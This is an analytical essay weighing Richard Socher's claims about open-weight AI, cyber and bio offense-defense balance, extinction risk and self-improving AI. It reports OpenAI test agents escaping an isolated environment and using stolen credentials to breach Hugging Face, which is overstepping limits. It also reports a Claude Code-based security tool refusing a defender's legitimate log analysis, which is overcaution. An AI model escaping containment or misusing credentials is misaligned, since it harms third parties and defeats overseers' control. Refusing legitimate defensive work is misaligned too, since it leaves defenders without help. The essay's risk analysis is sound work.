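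Judging each release by its marginal risk can allow a large total risk to build up. If each of ten releases makes an attacker 5% more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the attacker ends up 63% more capable than before the first release. A fixed limit on the capabilities of open models would prevent this, as would comparing each release with the world before the series began. Socher's replies don't include a fixed limit.

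The comparison with closed models has a similar weakness, because closed models come with protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, Z.ai's earlier open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks. An open model can therefore add risk even when a closed one has had the same ability for months.

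### The gap in cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that delay for hacking in the summer of 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how researchers gave leading models 70 specific hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company.

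In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a delay of six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores and caution that some of them rest on only a few tests:

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 157 |
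| GLM-5.3 | Open | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Closed | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 171 |

Epoch and AISI used different tasks and models, so Epoch's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's tests. GLM-5.3 also scores five points below Mythos Preview, so Lambert's comparison slightly overrated the open model. Its release therefore doesn't quite show what would happen if a model as capable as Mythos had open weights.

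A delay of half a year gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to find and repair weaknesses first, but this helps only if the repairs reach users. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received.

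Socher's point about laboratories doesn't apply to hacking. Someone trying to make a biological virus needs equipment, materials and practical skill, none of which AI supplies. A hacker still has to find a victim and get past the defences, but can do all of this from a computer, and an AI agent can carry out much of the attack as well as explain it. Socher's case that open models add little danger is therefore weakest in cybersecurity, where they are also only months behind closed models.

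## Does open research make AI safer, as Socher argues?

Socher also believes openness can reduce the danger. In the 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, just after saying that intentional misuse was real, he said open research would help people understand the threats from AI and find the best ways to counter them. He meant all three of Bengio's threats, including loss of control. He gave no example and moved straight on to doctored photographs.

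The usual argument that open research makes AI safer is that when researchers publish how they found a weakness, other people can repeat the test, correct mistakes and check their own models for the same fault. If a laboratory keeps the finding to itself, other developers have to discover the fault themselves, perhaps after it has hurt someone. But Socher said "open research", which is different from publishing a model's weights.

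### What methods allow and what weights allow

Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, has worked on several published methods for finding faults in AI models. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, generates a wide variety of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune explains that such methods uncover surprising abilities and failures in frontier models, and can help developers patch them automatically. Anyone who has read about such a method can try it on a closed model, because it mostly involves sending prompts and reading answers. Repairing a model is harder because it has to be retrained, and only the developer can retrain a closed model.

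With the weights, a researcher can also look at the numbers inside the model as it runs, retrain it, and keep testing the same version for as long as necessary. Wallace and colleagues needed this access for their worst-case test of gpt-oss, and they had it before release because OpenAI owned the weights. Now that the weights are public, an outsider who distrusts the result can repeat the experiment. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's closed models unless the company agrees.

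A developer could instead lend the weights to a few trusted laboratories. They could inspect the model closely without attackers getting a copy, but the developer would choose its own examiners and could end their access if it disliked their findings. Public weights let researchers examine the model independently, but they also make the findings harder to act on, because the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

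### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave supporters of open weights a better example than any laboratory study. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge in an isolated test environment. After weeks of attempts, the agents escaped onto the internet, and about 700 of them used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. Very little sensitive data leaked. 鲍 recounts the incident in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, drawing on an article that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote for the *Financial Times* that September.

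Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 log entries to interpret. They first tried a commercial security tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code, but it refused to answer because its safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker asking for help. The team switched to an open-weight model that Nvidia had developed from Z.ai's GLM-5.2. They set its safeguards themselves and then reconstructed the attack.

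Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, presented this as an irony because the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. The headline credited GLM-5.2 with containing the rogue agents, but Wolf described a more modest role for the open model, which was helping people work out what had happened.

Wolf concluded that developers should share their safety research, and that the AI community should build open-weight models for defence and distribute them widely before the next attack. Wolf's company profits from open models, but the problem he points to is real. A developer of closed models could fix part of it by approving defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, as OpenAI did for some users of GPT-5.6, but that wouldn't help a company that is attacked before it has been approved.

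### Socher's argument that defenders will win

In his essay *AI Safety Paradox*, Socher makes the more ambitious argument that very cheap intelligence will shift the advantage from attackers to defenders. People usually assume that attackers have the advantage, because an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. Socher repeated the argument to Thought Economics in March 2026.

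He assumes that any system, whether a computer network or a human body, has a large but finite number of attack vectors, *N*ᵈ. An attack vector is one route by which somebody can harm the system. Exploiting or defending a vector costs *c*, and *c* falls as intelligence gets cheaper. A defender with a budget of *B*ᵈ can therefore cover

*N* = *B*ᵈ / *c*

vectors. As *c* falls, *N* rises until it reaches *N*ᵈ, and the attacker has no way in. In the interview, Socher described how this would work in practice. He would have the same superintelligent AI attack his own system, then "inoculate" the system against everything the AI found. He also expects defenders to have more money, because far more people want to stop a deadly virus than want to make one.

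The algebra is sound, and costs don't have to fall as far as Socher thinks. He writes of *c* approaching zero, but *c* only has to fall to *B*ᵈ / *N*ᵈ. A defender with $6 million and 10,000 vectors can cover them all once each one costs $600. Socher also says the argument would fail if the number of vectors were infinite, or if attackers could cut their costs massively and defenders could not.

### Finding a weakness is cheaper than fixing it

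Socher's argument is weak because it uses a single cost for both testing whether an attack works and repairing the weakness. A defender has to do both. If testing costs *c* and repair costs *r*, defending *n* vectors costs *n*(*c* + *r*). Even if AI makes testing almost free, the defender still has to spend about *nr* unless AI also makes repairs cheaper.

The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. The system has 10,000 possible attack vectors, and AI cuts the cost of testing each from $100 to $1.

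| Assumption about repairs | Total cost before | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 vectors need a $500 repair | $6 million | $5.01 million |
| Only 100 vectors need a $500 repair | $1.05 million | $60,000 |
| All 10,000 need a repair, and AI also cuts its cost from $500 to $5 | $6 million | $60,000 |

If every vector needs an expensive repair, a hundredfold fall in the cost of testing cuts the defender's total costs by only about a sixth. An attacker, who needs no repairs, gets nearly the full saving. But Socher's argument holds up well if most tests find nothing wrong, because the defender's costs then fall by 94%, or if AI can write and install the repairs. So he is most likely to be right about software whose owner can search it thoroughly and update it automatically.

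Even there, security could get worse before it gets better. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a probability *x* of finding each one, independently. On average, attackers will know of 100 × *x*(1 − *x*) flaws that defenders have missed. That is 9 flaws when *x* is 10%, and 25 when better AI has raised *x* to 50%. The number falls back to 9 at 90% and reaches zero only when defenders find every flaw. Socher's essay describes the end of this process, but defenders first have to get through the period when attackers know of more flaws that defenders have missed.

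### Repairs take time to reach users

Fixing flaws also takes time. The campaign group PauseAI points out in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that a fix protects people only after developers have written it, published it and persuaded users to install it, which can take months. Attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. The fix may even help them, since AI can work backwards from it to the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

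Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable websites install a fix each week. If attackers need four weeks to build a working attack, about 6% of the sites are still exposed when they finish. If AI lets them build it in a day, about 91% are still exposed.

In his essay, Socher imagines a superintelligence that patches weaknesses "instantaneously". A company that runs its own online service could come close to that, because it can update the service for every user at once. The developers of a program that runs on other people's servers can't install a fix themselves, however quickly AI helps them write it.

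### Vaccines are harder than patches

The argument fits biology less well. To show that the number of threats is finite, Socher says that only about 40,000 variations of virus could viably infect people. He got this important figure from an AI agent made by his own company, You.com, which is poor support for it. Even if the figure is right, defenders may not be able to afford protection against that many viruses. If each vaccine cost $100 million to develop, development alone would cost $4 trillion for 40,000 viruses. Vaccines that each protect against many viruses would reduce the cost, but doctors would still have to test them and give them to billions of people.

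In the Thought Economics interview, Socher considered the case that worries people most, a virus that spreads silently around the world and then kills everyone. He replied that anyone with technology good enough to program such a virus could use it to build "a super vaccine" against all of them. He treats design as most of the work, but a vaccine also needs factories, trials and people willing to take it, whereas a virus copies itself and spreads without help. AI can make design easier for both sides and leave the defender with nearly all the remaining work, which is close to the condition under which Socher says his argument fails.

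The history of genome sequencing gives Socher's argument some support. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, and biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or more damaging. But making a working virus takes much more than reading a genome, so this is weak evidence about tools that help make one.

A commenter on the essay *six thoughts on ai safety* objects more broadly that relying on defence works only if friendly AI can defend against every dangerous technology in time. If ten such technologies each had an independent 95% chance of a timely defence, the chance of a timely defence against all ten would be about 60%. Socher's finite list of attack vectors covers one system at a time and doesn't address this objection.

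### Does the argument favour open weights?

Socher argues in a brief note near the end of his essay that open source makes a good outcome "much more likely", because if attackers and defenders have the same open-source AI, defenders can more easily predict attacks and secure their systems in advance. He didn't repeat this point in the 2026 interview.

This argument has some merit. The calculation with 100 hidden flaws assumed that the two sides search independently. If they run the same model in the same way, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can fix them before an attacker looks. The defender needs access to the attacker's model to do this.

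When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers and defenders get them on the same day, so defenders have no head start in searching for flaws, and they have more to do. If the developer instead gives defenders early access to a closed model, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Socher's wording allows for this, since he says that "a similar level of reasoning" on both sides would also be enough.

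A weakness of restricted access is that the developer has to decide who counts as a defender. It will probably include banks and large software firms, but it is more likely to overlook volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs, or a company in a country the developer's government distrusts. They can all download open weights without asking anyone. The defence argument therefore supports getting strong AI to as many defenders as possible, which fits early access for defenders followed by open release at least as well as it fits immediate release. The current delay of several months between closed and open models has a similar effect by accident, but only for defenders who can get and afford the closed models.

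### How likely does Socher think extinction is?

Socher is confident in defence, and he also thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity or take control of it. AI researchers often call the probability of such an outcome P(doom). "I think P(doom) is still 0," he said in 2024. He argued that any such probability should be based on data, and that no data so far pointed to doom. A language model learns to predict the next token, and he saw nothing in that task that would lead it to scheme. He imagined a model that realises it could predict perfectly if all text consisted of the letter A, and so kills everyone and writes A for ever, and he called the idea absurd. He also doubted that a superior intelligence could talk people into obeying it, since the most intelligent people don't run the world now.

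His host, Nathan Labenz, replied that many very unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. If a thousand independent scenarios each had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one happening would be about 1%. Socher accepted the logic and changed his answer to "10 to the minus whatever, a tiny, tiny number". He didn't explain why the sum should be tiny. His example of what might happen over the next five billion years was an alien species arriving with its own AI. Labenz's own estimate, which the transcript misattributes to Socher, was anywhere from 5% to 95%.

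Socher also thought that early preparation would be wasted. He compared it to planning how to stop a rogue computer in the days of vacuum tubes, and noted that none of the experts behind the early internet had foreseen that foreign powers would use it to interfere in elections. But the internet example also weakens his case, because it shows that experts can miss a serious harm. That makes it weaker evidence of safety that today's experts see no route to disaster.

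### AI that sets its own goals

Another reason, Socher said in 2024, was that no one worked on AI that sets its own goals, because "that doesn't make anyone any money". He suggested that a company might spend billions on such a system and find that it preferred to watch the sunset. He added that he might never call an AI fully superintelligent unless it set its own goals.

Two years later he was running Recursive, a company that aims to build superintelligence. He told Thought Economics that Recursive would let AI improve itself with "much, much less human intervention than any other lab", and that this might be the last step needed. According to the publisher's description of *The Eureka Machine*, Socher predicts a superintelligence that keeps improving itself until it reaches theoretical limits. In his blog post on "constructive optimism", he recommends trying to build superintelligence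 because the attempt will produce progress even if success is far off.

This isn't a flat contradiction, because a system can improve itself a great deal while pursuing an aim that somebody gave it. People set the purpose of the experiments that Recursive's Eureka Machine chooses. Socher may also have changed his definition of intelligence. In 2026 he described it as a volume with many dimensions, such as language, vision and social skill, and said that none of them was strictly necessary.

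But his 2024 argument is now much less reassuring. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into reducing human involvement in AI research. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while trying to solve a hard problem OpenAI had given them. That incident is a long way from extinction, but it shows that an AI can do serious unauthorised things without setting its own final goals.

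### Jeff Clune's view

Clune works towards the same goal as Socher but is far more worried about it. He writes that self-improving AI carries "tremendous risks" and that he has lost sleep over it, and he tells people who fear it, "I am one of you". In 2024, the year Socher complained of fearmongering, Clune, Bengio and others called on humanity in a *Science* paper to make AI safety a priority. Clune has also warned that open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new ideas without a fixed end point, pose special dangers because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them.

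Socher gives three reasons for working on self-improving AI despite its risks. He expects the benefits, such as cures for every disease, to outweigh the risks. He thinks somebody will build it whatever he does, so careful people should be among its builders. And he believes the same techniques can make AI safer, for example by searching for a model's faults.

His claim that self-improving AI is inevitable is the easiest to doubt. Even if it is certain to arrive, another well-funded company may make it arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research. Concern about this has spread beyond specialists. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quoted a physics professor who called full autonomy for such systems "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

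Clune promises that Recursive will put safety first and expand its safety work as the technology grows more powerful, but in his essay he doesn't name any test that the Eureka Machine must pass or any result that would make the company stop. He also doesn't discuss releasing weights or code. If he is right about the risks, publishing the whole system could spread a dangerous technology, so Recursive has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep it private. But outsiders can't run a private system to look for the surprises Clune warns about, so for now they have to rely on Recursive's account of how it behaves.
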